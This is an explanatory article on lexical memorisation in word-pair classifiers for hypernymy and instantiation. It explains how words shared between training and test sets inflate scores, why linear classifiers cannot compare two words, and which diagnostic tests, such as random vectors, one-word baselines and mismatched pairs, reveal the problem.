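# Lexical memorisation in classifiers: how words shared between training and test sets inflate scores, and what filtering them out shows

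## Classifying word pairs from embeddings

Lexical memorisation occurs when a classifier of word pairs learns to associate individual words with particular answers. Suppose the classifier must predict whether one word names a kind of another, as with *cat* and *animal*. If the answer was often yes for training pairs containing *animal*, the classifier can answer yes to any word paired with *animal*. It will often be right without having learned anything about how the two words relate, so its score overstates what it has learned when the test pairs reuse words from the training pairs. Computational linguists encountered the problem in the early 2010s, when they were testing whether embeddings, which are numerical representations of words, carry enough information to recover relations of meaning.

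### Words as lists of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers representing a word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and *delicious*, words that also occur near *spinach*, can guess that it names a leafy green.

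The simplest embeddings are counts of how often words occur near each other. In the textbook's figures from Wikipedia, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times, while *computer* occurs near *cherry* twice and near *digital* 1,670 times. The row of counts for a word is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the row for *cherry* is far more similar to the row for *strawberry* than to the one for *digital*. Later methods such as word2vec produce shorter and denser vectors, usually a few hundred numbers long. All of these vectors can be built from text that nobody has labelled.

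Similarity between two words' embeddings is good evidence that the words are related, but poor evidence of how. In *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014) listed the nearest neighbours of *cat* by one standard similarity measure. *Dog* came first at 0.32, then *animal* at 0.29 and *rabbit* at 0.27. The scores don't show that a cat is an animal but not a dog. The measure is also symmetric, so it gives *cat* and *animal* the same score in either order, although the relation between them holds in only one direction.

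That one-way relation is hypernymy, which holds between a narrower and a broader category word, as in *cat* and *animal*. Instantiation holds between a named entity and a category it belongs to, as in *Mumbai* and *city*. Much of the literature also uses the looser term lexical entailment, which also covers other inferences between words, such as from *flu* to *fever*.

### From two vectors to one answer

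Since similarity alone does not identify the relation, researchers turned to supervised learning: they collect pairs with the label yes or no and fit a classifier to them. A standard classifier takes a single list of numbers as input, so the two embeddings have to become one. Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings had only two numbers each, with *cat* at (0.2, 0.9) and *animal* at (0.5, 0.7). Concatenation writes one after the other and gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7). Difference subtracts them number by number and gives (0.3, −0.2). In general, for a first word x and a second word y:

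- concatenation: (x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)
- difference: (y₁ − x₁, …, yₙ − xₙ)

Some researchers subtract in the other order, which only flips the signs. A word's slot is its position in the pair, first or second.

Concatenation keeps all the information in both embeddings, but the classifier has to learn that numbers in the same position correspond. Difference builds in that correspondence but discards where the two words lie in the space. As Weeds and colleagues pointed out, a difference of zero can mean that both words often occur in some context or that neither ever does. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, tried both methods on embeddings of 1,000 numbers, so their classifiers received 2,000 numbers under concatenation and 1,000 under difference.

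The simplest classifiers in this literature are linear. Logistic regression, which Vassar College's *Gradient Descent* (2025) sets out in lecture slides, multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Here z is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. If the sum is positive, the probability is above one half and the classifier answers yes. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, describe this geometrically. The weights define a plane through the space of inputs, and the classifier answers yes to every pair on one side of it. A linear support vector machine (SVM), the other common choice, also uses a plane, but the one with the widest margin between the two classes. In both classifiers,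 each input number contributes to the sum independently of the others, which is why linear classifiers have trouble relating one word to the other.

A neural network puts one or more hidden layers between input and output. Each unit in a hidden layer computes its own weighted sum and passes it through a curved function, and the next layer works on those results instead of the raw numbers. Because of the curve, the effect of one input number can depend on the value of another, so the network can in principle respond to a combination of first and second word. Gupta and colleagues compared this design with logistic regression, which they implemented as the same kind of network without hidden layers. They tried one to four hidden layers, but performance declined from three onwards, so they reported results for one and two.

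### Scoring the answers

Researchers divide their labelled pairs into three sets to estimate how well a classifier will do on new pairs. They fit the weights on the training set, choose settings such as the number of hidden units on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final score. Gupta and colleagues used 80% of their pairs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) used 70%, 5% and 25%.

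Accuracy, the share of right answers, is a poor score when one label is rare. Course slides from Wellesley College give the example of a classifier meant to find passages about smell for literary scholars: by labelling every paragraph "not about smell" it could reach 99.99% accuracy and find nothing. Precision and recall avoid this. Precision is the share of the classifier's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which Hockenmaier's course slides write as:

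F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

A classifier can get a fairly high F1 by answering yes to every pair, which matters for interpreting almost every F1 score in this field. Its recall is 1 because it misses no positives, and its precision is p, the share of positives in the data, so its F1 is 2p / (p + 1). That is 0.67 when half the pairs are positive and 0.40 when a quarter are. Gupta and colleagues used test sets of both kinds and reported this always-positive baseline for each. A classifier that guesses at random, saying yes at the true rate, gets only 0.50 on the first kind and 0.25 on the second. An F1 of 0.60 on balanced data is therefore worse than the score from answering yes to every pair.

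### How a random split repeats words

The usual way to make the three sets is a random split, which assigns each pair to a set by chance. With duplicates removed, no pair lands in two sets. Single words do, as four pairs are enough to show:

| Set | First slot | Second slot | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | cat | animal | yes |
| Training | dog | vehicle | no |
| Test | dog | animal | yes |
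| Test | cat | vehicle | no |

All four pairs are different, but every word in the test set also occurs in training, in the same slot, and *animal* and *vehicle* have the same labels as in training. A classifier that ignored the first word would get both test pairs right. This recurrence of words across sets is called lexical overlap. In research on sentence pairs, the same term means that a premise and a hypothesis share words. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) measures this as the number of unique words common to both texts divided by the number in the shorter one.

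Researchers can remove the overlap by dividing the vocabulary before they divide the pairs, or by filtering the training data afterwards. Every word in the test set is then unseen, meaning that it had no labelled example in training. The classifier still has plenty of information about an unseen word, because the word's embedding comes from text that contains it. If *rabbit* is unseen but *cat* and *dog* are not, the embedding of *rabbit* lies close to theirs, and what the classifier learned about them should apply to *rabbit* too. Jurafsky and Martin give this as a main advantage of embeddings, because older classifiers needed the same words to appear in training and test, while a classifier that uses embeddings can manage with words of similar meaning. It is therefore fair to expect good answers on unseen words, since getting them is arguably the whole reason for using embeddings.

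### Two datasets and the first warnings

How much the overlap matters depends on the data, and two datasets recur throughout this literature. The first is BLESS, introduced by Baroni and Lenci (2011) in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*. They chose 200 concrete nouns, such as *alligator*, and listed for each its broader terms (*animal*), other members of its class (*lizard*), its parts (*mouth*), typical attributes and events, and random words. They matched the random words to the related ones in frequency and kept only those that crowd workers unanimously rated as unrelated. BLESS was designed for inspecting embeddings, not for testing classifiers. Levy and colleagues, following earlier practice, turned it into a hypernymy test by counting the broader terms as positive and the class members, parts and random nouns as negative. That gave 14,547 pairs, of which 1,337 were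 positive, so labelling every pair positive would give an F1 of about 0.17. Each of the 200 nouns occurs in about 73 pairs on average, so a random split will almost certainly put every one of them in both the training and test sets.

The second dataset, from *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics* (Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues, 2012), has 1,385 positive and 1,385 negative pairs. The positives are hypernym pairs from WordNet, a database of English words linked by relations of meaning. To make the negatives, Baroni and colleagues reversed a third of the positives, so that *pope–leader* became *leader–pope*, and shuffled words across the positives to make the rest. They then checked by hand that none of the negatives was a true hypernym pair. Later descriptions, including Roller and Erk's, mention only the shuffling. The omission matters because a classifier can reject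 a reversed pair just from the general word in first position, without comparing the two words.

Roller and Erk also stressed that the negatives in the 2012 data reuse words from the positives. A word like *leader* can therefore occur with both labels, and by itself it is a weaker clue to the label than a broader term in BLESS. The words also recur less often than in BLESS. In *Inclusive yet Selective*, Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014) counted 1,376 different narrower terms and 1,016 different broader ones in the 2,770 pairs.

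Baroni and colleagues had introduced concatenation with an SVM to detect entailment, and it seemed to work very well. The first warnings came in August 2014, in two papers at COLING in Dublin. In one, Roller and colleagues sorted BLESS pairs into four relations. When words could appear in both the training and test sets, their concatenation classifier reached an accuracy of 0.98 and their difference classifier 0.90. When they excluded test words from training, the concatenation classifier fell to 0.76, below the difference classifier at 0.84. They concluded that the concatenation classifier was "memorizing, rather than learning the hypernymy relation".

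Weeds and colleagues suspected that their classifiers were picking up information from the training pairs alone, so they replaced the embeddings with random vectors, which carry no meaning. On their BLESS data, the results did not differ significantly from those with real embeddings, which had exceeded 95% accuracy on hypernymy. They, too, then removed any training pair that shared a word with the test data.

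Both groups treated this as a problem to remove before their main experiment. Levy and colleagues devoted a paper to it the following year and named it lexical memorization, which they defined as a classifier learning to predict the label from the presence of a particular word in a particular slot.

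## How a classifier succeeds by memorising single words

The slot is essential to Levy and colleagues' definition, because the same word can predict opposite labels in different slots. *Animal* in the second slot is good evidence of a true hypernym pair, but in the first slot it is evidence against one, because few words in the datasets are broader than *animal*.

An invented example shows how well a classifier can do by memorising single words. Suppose that a training set has 200 pairs. *Animal* is the second word in 100 of them, and 90 of those are true. *Computer* is the second word in the other 100, and 5 of those are true. The best rule that uses only the second word is a lookup table that gives yes for *animal* and no for *computer*. On test pairs with the same proportions, the table is right for 90 of every 100 *animal* pairs and 95 of every 100 *computer* pairs, so its accuracy is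 92.5%. Its F1 is 0.92, compared with 0.64 for answering yes every time.

More generally, let q(v) be the share of pairs that have the word v in second position, and p(v) the share of those pairs that are true. The accuracy of the lookup table is then:

accuracy = Σ q(v) · max(p(v), 1 − p(v)), summed over all second words v

The table does well here because each word occurred much more often with one label than with the other. If each had occurred in as many true pairs as false ones, the table would be right only half the time, even though every test word had also occurred in training. The shortcut therefore requires lexical overlap, but overlap alone isn't enough.

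Hypernym datasets tend to repeat a few second words, the broader word in each pair, very often. Washio and Kato, in *Undersampling Improves Hypernymy Prototypicality Learning*, trace this to the thesauri that the pairs come from. A thesaurus is roughly a tree, in which a broad word has many narrower words below it but a narrow word has only one or a few broader words above it. In the true pairs of the 2012 dataset by Baroni and colleagues, they found that half of the broader words occur once, while the most frequent occurs 60 times. No narrower word occurs more than 4 times. The BLESS test set in *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), a comparison of methods for detecting hypernymy, has 1,185 hypernym pairs but only 129 different broader words, an average of about nine pairs per broader word.

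### Why a linear score cannot match two words

A lookup table ignores the first word altogether. A linear classifier does use both words, but it judges them separately. With concatenated embeddings, half of its weights multiply the numbers of the first word x and the other half multiply those of the second word y. If a and b are the two halves and c is the constant, the score of a pair is:

score(x, y) = a · x + b · y + c

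The classifier answers yes if the score is above some threshold. The first word contributes a · x to the score and the second contributes b · y, and neither contribution depends on the other word.

With difference vectors and weights w, the score is w · (y − x) + c, which equals −w · x + w · y + c. This is the same formula with b = −a, so a word that raises the score in second position lowers it by the same amount in first position. This helps with reversed pairs such as animal–cat, because a broad word lowers the score when it comes first, but the classifier still doesn't compare the two words.

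To see what goes wrong, suppose that *cat* contributes 0.4 and *sofa* 0.1 in first position, that *animal* contributes 1.2 and *furniture* 0.9 in second position, and that the constant is zero. The four possible pairs get these scores:

| First word | with *animal* (1.2) | with *furniture* (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* (0.4) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| *sofa* (0.1) | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Both false pairs, cat–furniture and sofa–animal, score higher than the true pair sofa–furniture. Other contributions would change the numbers, but they could not solve the problem, because the two true pairs and the two false pairs always have the same total:

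score(cat, animal) + score(sofa, furniture)
= a · cat + b · animal + a · sofa + b · furniture + 2c
= score(cat, furniture) + score(sofa, animal)

Suppose a threshold t accepted both true pairs and rejected both false ones. The true pairs' scores would then add up to more than 2t, and the false pairs' scores to at most 2t. But the two sums are equal, so no such threshold exists, and the classifier must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. The proof makes no assumption about the embeddings or the weights, so longer embeddings and more training data don't help. The sigmoid function in logistic regression doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

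An example from *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of human ratings of how far one word is a type of another, shows how large the resulting errors can be. People rated mammal–animal 10.0 and plant–animal 0.13. Ordinary least squares, a linear regression on the concatenated embeddings, predicted 7.14 and 6.95, and ridge regression, which is also linear, predicted 7.43 and 7.39. Both pairs end in *animal*, so each model's two predictions differ only because of the contributions of *mammal* and *plant*. Lowering the contribution of *plant* would widen the gap, but it would also lower the prediction for every other pair that begins with *plant*, including true ones such as plant–organism.

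Gupta and colleagues ran into the same problem with named entities. They made negative examples, called confounders, by altering true pairs in controlled ways. In one version, they replaced the right category with a random wrong one, as in *George Washington–river*. They drew the wrong categories from the same distribution as the right ones, so the category word alone was little help in predicting the label. On unseen words, logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.55, below the 0.67 for answering yes to every pair. Networks with one and two hidden layers reached 0.85 and 0.82.

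Linear classifiers do much better on data with few crossed pairs of this kind. In BLESS, for example, the negatives for *alligator* include *lizard* and *mouth*. These words are rarely the broader term in a true pair, so a classifier can reject the pairs based on the second word alone.

### The missing term in the kernel

Levy and colleagues reached the same conclusion by examining how a support vector machine scores a pair. An SVM can compute its score by comparing the new pair with certain training pairs near the boundary between the classes, known as support vectors:

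score(x, y) = Σ αᵢ K((x, y), (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + c, summed over the support vectors (xᵢ, yᵢ)

The weight αᵢ is positive if the training pair had the label yes and negative if it had the label no. K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two pairs are. In a linear SVM it takes these forms:

- concatenation: K = x · xᵢ + y · yᵢ
- difference: K = x · xᵢ + y · yᵢ − x · yᵢ − y · xᵢ

Levy and colleagues scaled all embeddings to length 1, so each product is the cosine similarity of two words. Under concatenation, the kernel adds the similarity of the two first words to the similarity of the two second words. Under difference, it also subtracts the two similarities between the first word of one pair and the second word of the other. Neither version contains x · y, the similarity between the two words of the new pair, so the classifier cannot detect whether or how those words are related.

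This is another form of the additive score. Under concatenation, a is the sum of all αᵢxᵢ and b is the sum of all αᵢyᵢ. The weights for the second slot are therefore a weighted sum of the vectors for the second words in the training pairs, with positive coefficients for some and negative coefficients for others.

Levy and colleagues add that polynomial kernels also lack x · y and so suffer from the same flaw. The term is indeed missing, but the limit proved above does not carry over. A simple quadratic kernel squares the linear one, and the square contains the product (x · xᵢ)(y · yᵢ), which is large only when both words resemble their counterparts in the training pair. Suppose that all animal words had the embedding (1, 0) and all furniture words (0, 1), and that the classifier had two support vectors of equal weight, dog–animal and chair–furniture. These are the scores before adding the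 constant:

| New pair | Linear kernel | Quadratic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| cat–animal | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| cat–furniture | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Unlike the linear kernel, the quadratic kernel can separate the true pair from the false one. It does this by learning that words in one region of the space go with category words in a particular region, so it needs training pairs from each region. Without a training pair about vehicles, it would have no basis for accepting car–vehicle. A term for x · y would at least measure the similarity between *car* and *vehicle*, whatever the training pairs were about.

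The extra flexibility seems to have helped little. Levy and colleagues tested both linear and quadratic kernels, and across all their classifiers the share of mismatched pairs accepted was close to the share of true pairs accepted. Kernels that included x · y improved F1 only slightly.

### Identity, prototypicality and association

The additive formula limits how a linear classifier can combine two words, but it leaves open what the classifier has learned about each of them. It may know *animal* only as a word that usually came with a yes, or it may have picked up what category words have in common. A nonlinear classifier can also learn which words go together. These possibilities differ in how well they carry over to unseen words:

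| What the classifier learns | Example | Does it help with unseen words? | Can a linear classifier learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a word | *animal* in second position means yes | No | Yes |
| Prototypicality | a word that looks like a category word means yes | Yes | Yes |
| Association | names like *Einstein* go with *scientist* | Only near the training words | No |

Memorising a word's identity is easiest to picture with one-hot vectors, which have a position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in question and 0 everywhere else. Each word then has its own weight, and the list of weights is a lookup table. An embedding has no position reserved for *animal*, but *animal* has the same embedding every time it occurs, and in practice no other word shares it, so a classifier can still use the embedding to identify the word.

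In the dataset of Gupta and colleagues, the second slot holds one of 577 categories, each represented by an embedding y of 1,000 numbers. Giving every category a chosen score b · y means solving 577 equations for the 1,000 weights in b. A solution exists for any choice of scores as long as no category's embedding is a weighted sum of the others. A linear classifier could therefore memorise any label for each category, even labels assigned by coin toss. This is not guaranteed for the first slot, because its 4,750 entities outnumber the weights. Even for the categories, training does not necessarily find such a solution, and common precautions such as stopping early make finding one less likely.

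This explains Weeds and colleagues' result with random vectors. A random list of numbers identifies a word just as reliably as a real embedding, so a classifier that relies on word identity loses little when random vectors replace embeddings that carry meaning. Large language models also retain information about the exact word, although they compute a new representation for each context. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how well a word's identity can be decoded from these representations fluctuates from layer to layer instead of declining steadily with depth.

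Knowing a word's identity can still be useful. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) argue in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* that applications often involve new pairs in which one or both words have already occurred separately, and that a word's "prior probability" of being a hypernym is then evidence.

Real embeddings also place similar words close together, which makes prototypicality possible. If the weights give *animal* a high score, they will tend to do the same for words with similar embeddings, including words that never occurred in a training pair. *Hypernyms under Siege* gives the example of *device* in the BLESS training set and *appliance* in the test set. The two words are similar and both are typical category words, so a classifier may have learned the region of the space where such words lie without memorising *appliance*.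 Levy and colleagues proposed that their classifiers were mainly learning whether the second word is a likely category word and, to a lesser extent, whether the first is a likely member. Such a classifier can do quite well on unseen words and still accept sofa–animal.

Some papers treat prototypicality as a form of lexical memorisation, but Washio and Kato regard them as separate problems. They reasoned that if a classifier had learned prototypicality properly, a category word's score would not depend on how often the word occurred in training. On three datasets, they found correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 between frequency and average score. These correlations alone are not conclusive, because frequent words such as *food* and *vehicle* are also very general, and high scores might be correct for them anyway.

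Washio and Kato found stronger evidence when they limited how many true training pairs each category word could have. The correlation fell in every case. On unseen words, F1 for concatenation rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on the *HyperLex* data and from 0.70 to 0.73 on the 2012 dataset, even though the classifiers had less training data. With a random split, the same change lowered F1 very slightly on both datasets. Before the limit, the weights had apparently shifted towards the embeddings of the most frequent words, which helped when those words appeared again in the test set and hurt when they didn't.

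Association involves both words, so it falls outside the definition of lexical memorisation. A network with hidden layers can store the fact that *Einstein* goes with *scientist*, or that any name in the region of scientists' names does, without giving *scientist* a high score for every entity. It might then accept *Mendel–scientist* correctly without having learned anything about instantiation in general. Gupta and colleagues suggest that both prototypicality and association may explain why their network scored higher when test words had also occurred in training. It may have learned "which concepts make good categories in general", or links between certain categories and their entities.

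### What the learned weights resemble

Roller and Erk wanted to know why classifiers with such an obvious limitation kept performing well. They first tested the most pessimistic explanation, that the classifier merely memorises which words are hypernyms. For each of four datasets, they trained logistic regression on concatenated embeddings and took the half of the weights that applies to the broader word. This half is as long as an embedding, so they could look for the words whose embeddings were most similar to it. If the classifier had only memorised its training data, they expected most of these words to come from that data.

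Very few did. For BLESS, the five nearest words were *goods*, *lifeform*, *item*, *equipment* and *herbivore*. For a medical dataset, they included *unlockable* and *team-up*, which have no obvious connection to medicine. Roller and Erk concluded that memorising particular words could not explain the earlier successes.

They then compared the weights with contexts instead of words. Their embeddings came from a large table of how often each word occurs in each grammatical context. A standard method of compressing such a table gives each word and each context a vector, and the product of a word's vector and a context's vector approximates their entry in the table. If the classifier's weights point in the same direction as a context's vector, words that often occur in that context get high scores.

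For BLESS, all six nearest contexts contained "such as", followed by *submarine*, *ship*, *seal*, *plane*, *rack* or *rope*. For the medical data, all six contained "such as" or "including". Phrases like "animals such as cats" are called Hearst patterns, after Marti Hearst, who used them in 1992 to find hypernyms in text. The classifier had received only embeddings and labels, not sentences, yet its weights favoured words that people use to introduce examples.

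The pattern was weaker in the other two datasets. It appeared in two of the six nearest contexts for the 2012 data, where the same words occur in true and false pairs, and in only one of the six for a dataset that mixes many relations, including cause and effect. When Roller and Erk retrained on the mixed dataset with only hypernym pairs as positives, "such as" contexts rose to the top there too.

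The contexts are good evidence that the classifier had learned something general about category words. The list of nearest words is weaker evidence against memorisation. The weights mix many training words, so the closest embedding may well belong to a word that lies between them, such as *lifeform*, even if the classifier scores each training word exactly as a lookup table would. The list was also drawn from a vocabulary of 250,000 words, any of which could rank above the training words. The analysis therefore makes it unlikely that memorising word identities alone explains the classifier's performance, but a classifier could favour "such as" contexts and still give higher scores to the words it has seen most often, as Washio and Kato's results suggest.

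The analysis also does not show that the classifier had learned hypernymy as a relation. Roller and Erk accept the argument about the additive score and call it a "fundamental ceiling" on these classifiers. Levy and colleagues had already found weaker traces of Hearst patterns, with *such* among the contexts that favoured a yes, and had pointed out that the embeddings split each pattern in two. In their data, "animals such as cats" produces one record that *such* came after *animal* and another that *such* came two words before *cat*. Neither record includes the other word of the pair. Roller and Erk's contexts are richer, so the embedding of *animal* can reflect the whole context "such as cat", but a linear classifier cannot check that context against the first word of the pair, so *animal* adds the same amount to the score whether the first word is *cat* or *sofa*.

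## Tests that reveal memorisation

A classifier that has memorised single words should keep most of its score when it loses access to all other information. Researchers have checked this by replacing the embeddings with plain word identities or random numbers, and by hiding one word of each pair. They have also tested unmodified classifiers on false pairs made of words that usually appear in true pairs.

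### Word identity alone

Levy and colleagues trained classifiers using only a one-hot vector for the second word of each pair. Such a classifier can only memorise which label goes with each second word, so its score measures how well that memorisation does on the dataset. They then added contextual features, which record the words that occur near a given word in Wikipedia, and trained again. If the score barely rises, this information about meaning has added little beyond the word's identity.

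They did this on random splits of five datasets, including BLESS and the 2012 dataset by Baroni and colleagues. For the 2010 dataset by Kotlerman and colleagues, annotators had judged entailment between nouns that occur in similar contexts. Turney and Mohammad's 2014 dataset mixes many relations, and Levy, Dagan and Goldberger's dataset from the same year consists of nouns from medical texts. The table gives the F1 scores. The always-positive baseline is calculated from the share of true pairs in each full dataset.

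| Dataset | Pairs | Yes to every pair | Identity of second word | With contextual features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 0.46 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| BLESS 2011 | 14,547 | 0.17 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 | 0.67 | 0.638 | 0.802 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 0.70 | 0.644 | 0.747 |
| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 0.14 | 0.302 | 0.370 |

On BLESS, the contextual features added nothing. Levy and colleagues noted that the gain was below 0.10 on the larger datasets and concluded that much of the classifiers' success came from lexical memorisation. The BLESS results support this very well and the medical results fairly well, because on both datasets the lookup table scores far above the always-positive baseline. On the other three datasets it scores below that baseline. It may still have learned something there, since a precise classifier can get a low F1 by missing many true pairs.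 But on the Kotlerman data even the classifier with contextual features scores below the baseline, so the small gap between the two scores is little evidence of where any success came from.

The 2012 dataset shows the largest gain, from 0.638 to 0.802. Because its false pairs reuse the words of its true pairs, a word's identity can even be misleading. Suppose *leader* is the second word in one true pair and one false pair. If the true pair is in the training set and the false pair is in the test set, the lookup table wrongly labels the false pair as true.

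The test covers only the second slot, so it would miss a classifier that had memorised first words. It also shows only that memorising would be enough to reach a given score. Levy and colleagues' second classifier had the contextual features as well as the word's identity, and a classifier with embeddings alone might reach 0.960 on BLESS partly through prototypicality.

### Random vectors in place of embeddings

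Weeds and colleagues replaced word embeddings with random vectors of 1,000 numbers each. They chose that length because their real vectors had only 398 non-zero entries on average. A classifier that memorises words should score almost as well with the random vectors, provided that the test words also occur in training.

Their main BLESS task had 1,976 word pairs, half of them true. The false half contained reversed hypernym pairs, pairs from the same class, part-whole pairs and random pairs. Random vectors had matched the 95% accuracy of real embeddings on this task. They also matched real embeddings on a second task, deciding whether two words belonged to the same class, where real embeddings scored over 90%.

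After Weeds and colleagues removed the words shared between training and test sets, no classifier exceeded 52% on any dataset with random vectors, while the best classifier with real embeddings reached about 75% on the BLESS hypernymy task. The difference must come from the resemblance between the embeddings of unseen words and training words, which random vectors lack. Control tasks apply a similar idea to probes, small classifiers trained on a larger model's internal representations, by randomising the labels instead of the vectors.

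A random-vector test can fail to detect memorisation if the vectors are too short. In *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*, Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016) assembled 9,600 word pairs in which each word occurred 4.5 times on average. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. With their nine real features, it distinguished hypernym pairs from unrelated ones with an F1 of 0.918. With thirteen random features, it could not tell them apart, and its F1 was 0.496. They suggested that thirteen random features were too few for the classifier to find useful ones.

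Another possible explanation is that the researchers drew new random numbers for each pair instead of drawing them once for each word. Their description doesn't say which they did. If they drew new numbers for each pair, the input would not have identified either word, so the classifier would have had nothing to memorise even with a thousand random features. Whichever explanation is right, the random features did not reveal a problem that the same researchers then found with mismatched pairs.

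### One word of the pair

Using real embeddings, Weeds and colleagues' hypernymy classifier scored 75% when it received only the embedding of the second word. Because it had no information about the first word, this score doesn't show that it had learned anything about hypernymy as a relation. The two classifiers that used both words scored lower, with 74% for the difference classifier and 68% for the concatenation classifier.

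Weeds and colleagues also built a dataset from WordNet in which no word occurs more than once in the same position. The second word alone gave 69%, compared with 75% for difference and 74% for concatenation, so the first word contributed something. But 69% is still high for a classifier given only one word of each pair. The false pairs were reversed hypernym pairs and pairs of words from the same class, so their second words would usually be more specific than those in the true pairs. Weeds and colleagues suggested that general words share certain features whatever their topic, which would let a classifier recognise them.

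The interpretation of a one-word score depends on the split. If test words also occur in training, the score can reflect both word identity and prototypicality, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. Santus and colleagues published further results that the Weeds group had calculated on slightly reduced versions of its datasets, apparently without removing shared words. On BLESS, the second word alone gave an F1 of 0.978, compared with 0.967 for the concatenated pair. Under a lexical split, a classifier that had only memorised word identities would have to guess, so a one-word score above chance points to prototypicality.

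Levy and colleagues ran their one-word test under a lexical split. They compared the best classifier that used only the second word with the best of all their supervised classifiers, and with a simple rule that accepts a pair if the cosine similarity of its two words exceeds a threshold. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Second word only | Best supervised classifier | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
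| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.375 | 0.408 | 0.461 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.663 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.649 | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

On four of the five datasets, adding the first word improved F1 by less than 0.05. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were ignoring most of the information in the first word. The evidence is again most convincing on BLESS and the medical data, where classifiers given only the second word do much better than answering yes to every pair. On the Kotlerman and Turney data, even the best supervised classifier scores below the always-positive baseline for the full dataset, so there is little success for memorisation to explain. The cosine rule beat every supervised classifier on two datasets, but answering yes to every pair in the full Kotlerman dataset would also give its score of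 0.461 there, so the rule may have accepted nearly every pair.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) tested models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and found that a model given no information about the molecule still did well on a random split.

A high one-word score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a classifier given both words uses it, a distinction that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also makes. Evidence that a shortcut can exist without a model relying on it comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) started from examples that a model could label correctly from part of the input. They edited the rest of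 the input so that the right answer changed, and found that models given the full input did use the edited context, even when the unedited part contained a strong cue for the original answer. A neural classifier of word pairs may likewise use both words together, but a linear one is much less able to, because it cannot match one word to the other.

### Mismatched pairs

To find out what a classifier does with both words, researchers can give it false pairs in which each word looks right for its slot. Levy and colleagues built such pairs from the true pairs in the test set. They collected all the first words and all the second words, formed every combination, and removed the combinations that were already in the test set as true pairs. If the true pairs are banana–fruit, cat–animal and sofa–furniture, there are nine combinations, and removing the three true ones leaves six mismatched pairs,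 including banana–animal. With T for the set of true test pairs and Tₓ and Tᵧ for their first and second words, the set of mismatched pairs is:

S = (Tₓ × Tᵧ) \ T

This set grows very quickly, so they tested each classifier on a sample of it. They defined a classifier's match error as the share of mismatched pairs it accepts, and compared this with its recall on the true pairs. A classifier that only checks whether each word is typical of its slot should accept about the same share of mismatched and true pairs. One that had learned the relation would have high recall and a match error near zero.

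Across all their classifiers and datasets, the line that best fitted the results was:

match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier on this line that accepts 80% of the true pairs also accepts about 75% of the mismatched ones. When Levy and colleagues used kernels that account for the similarity between the two words, the ratio of these rates fell to 0.618, so a classifier that accepts 80% of the true pairs would still accept about 49% of the mismatched ones. They had switched to lexical splits before this experiment, so the classifiers could not have been recalling the labels of particular training words, and the result is evidence of prototypicality instead.

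*Hypernyms under Siege* reports a similar test on BLESS with a random split, where classifiers could also use the identities of training words. The researchers added 139 mismatched pairs, such as rifle–animal and salmon–weapon, to the test data for a logistic regression classifier, which labelled 121 of them as hypernym pairs. The classifier's average precision over the top 100 pairs, which is high when true pairs get the highest scores, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. On the same data, average precision rose from 0.818 to 0.882 for an unsupervised measure, which compares the contexts of the two words and needs no labelled pairs.

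In the most extreme failure, Santus and colleagues' random forest accepted up to 100% of the mismatched pairs they built from the same words that had formed true pairs in training. Eight of the classifier's nine features describe one word at a time, for example its frequency. The ninth compares the two words by measuring how many of their most typical contexts they share.

They then added 3,200 mismatched pairs to their data as examples of unrelated words, and trained and tested again. Overall F1 fell from 0.907 to 0.84, but the classifier now labelled only 576 of the 6,400 unrelated pairs as hypernyms, so it was wrong on at most 18% of the 3,200 mismatched pairs. The one feature that compares the two words probably helped, since a classifier needs some information about how the words relate to reject a pair in which each word looks right on its own.

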